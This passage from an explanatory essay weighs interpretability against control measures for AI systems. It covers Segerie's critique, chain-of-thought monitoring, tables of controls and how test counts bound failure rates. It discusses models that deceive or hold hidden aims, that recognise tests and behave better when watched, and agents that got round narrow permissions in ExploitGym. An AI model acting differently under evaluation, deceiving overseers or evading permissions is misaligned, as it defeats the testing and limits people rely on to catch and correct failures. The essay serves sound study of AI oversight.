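Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. They also found that as they trained with more computation, their measures of readability improved and the loss in performance did not grow. These are the company's own results for a small model. The concept layer holds only about 4 per cent of the weights, so a person inspecting the model can see which concepts led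 to a word but not how the rest of the network arrived at those concepts, which is what people most need to know about a system that might have a hidden aim.

### Segerie's case for doing without

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that other methods can probably achieve any goal of interpretability better. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, its researchers would be far more likely to have caught it through ordinary prompting than through interpretability alone.

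One of his reasons was that a feature is not dangerous in itself, since a network with a feature for guns may simply be good at recognising guns. Another was that a model may be disposed to deceive people without having a plan to do so that a researcher could find. He quoted a comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. He also worried that researchers who had understood a small mechanism would feel close to a guarantee. He preferred to keep models reasoning in plain English, which people could monitor, and thought it about 60 per cent likely that the first systems able to plan a catastrophe would have to reason in text.

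Much of what researchers have learned since 2025 supports Segerie's criticism of Nanda's list of reasons for interpretability. OpenAI's detection of cheating and METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face both relied mainly on text that the models had written. Nanda now puts reading the chain of thought first.

But Segerie's claim does not hold for every use, because Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model had suspicions it had not written down. He was right about which method to try first, but that method will become less useful if OpenAI is right that chains of thought will get harder to monitor.

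### Controls that need no explanation

People who cannot explain a system can still restrict what it does and watch what happens. Engineers and doctors do this in several ways:

| Control | What people do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tested limits | Use the system only in conditions that the tests covered | How it performed there, and whether conditions have changed |
| Narrow permissions | Let an agent read a hospital's records but not delete them | Which actions would do serious harm |
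| Independent backup | Fit a separate safeguard, like the emergency brake that stopped the test car for a cyclist | Which events should trigger it, and whether it shares the main system's faults |
| Automatic stops | Halt the system at a fixed limit, as the exchange did in 2010 | Which measurable change comes before serious damage |
| Staged release | Start with a few users and add more if nothing goes wrong | Which harms to look for, and how long they take to appear |

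All of these require knowing the system's effects, but not the reasons for its decisions. Drug regulators rely heavily on staged trials because they cannot predict from theory which drugs will work. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there.

Testing also has a calculable limit. If a system has a fixed chance *p* of a serious failure on each run, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5 per cent of the time is about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 clean tests, then, the chance of failure on each run could still plausibly be 1 in 1,000. If customers use the system 100,000 times a day, that would mean about 100 serious failures a day, which may be tolerable if a backup catches most of them and people can repair the rest.

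### Where testing and limits fail

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and often they don't. Doctors face this problem whenever they treat a patient unlike those in the trials. An X-ray program may become much less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment. A company can limit the program to the machines on which it was tested, but companies sell general-purpose models because customers can use them for things nobody has listed. A company can instead restrict what the model is allowed to do, but an agent that can do very little is worth less to customers.

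A more serious problem arises when a system can recognise a test. A drug has the same chemistry in a trial and in a pharmacy, but a language model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Its good behaviour in those tests then reveals nothing about ordinary use, and only the tests it fails to recognise count:

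| Share of 3,000 clean tests that the model recognises | Tests that count | Failure rate that the tests cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80% | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 99% | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | Any rate |

The assumption is extreme, since a model that suspects a test will not necessarily behave better. But a model could realistically recognise a large share of its tests, since the models in OpenAI's study wrote that they suspected a test in more than half of their attempts at one evaluation. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much if the model recognises nearly all of them.

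The best argument that control requires understanding is that people need to know something about why a model behaved well before they can rely on its test results. But when Anthropic's researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested, they needed to understand only that one influence on its decisions.

Developers can also check a random sample of what a model does for customers, where there is no test for it to recognise. This works for harms that show up in the sample and that people can put right. Narrow permissions limit what a model can do even if it behaves badly, unless it finds a way round them, as OpenAI's agents did in ExploitGym.

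Trials, staged release and sampling all require people to see some failures and learn from them, so they do not work when a single failure cannot be undone. Researchers could stop the vitamin trial because the harm appeared patient by patient. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something irreversible each time it runs, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a million runs. Ruling out a risk of that size would take about three million tests without a failure, and the system would have to not recognise any of them as tests. Most developers could not run that many realistic tests, so they would have to put the irreversible action out of the system's reach, or know enough about the system's aims to be confident that it would not take that action.
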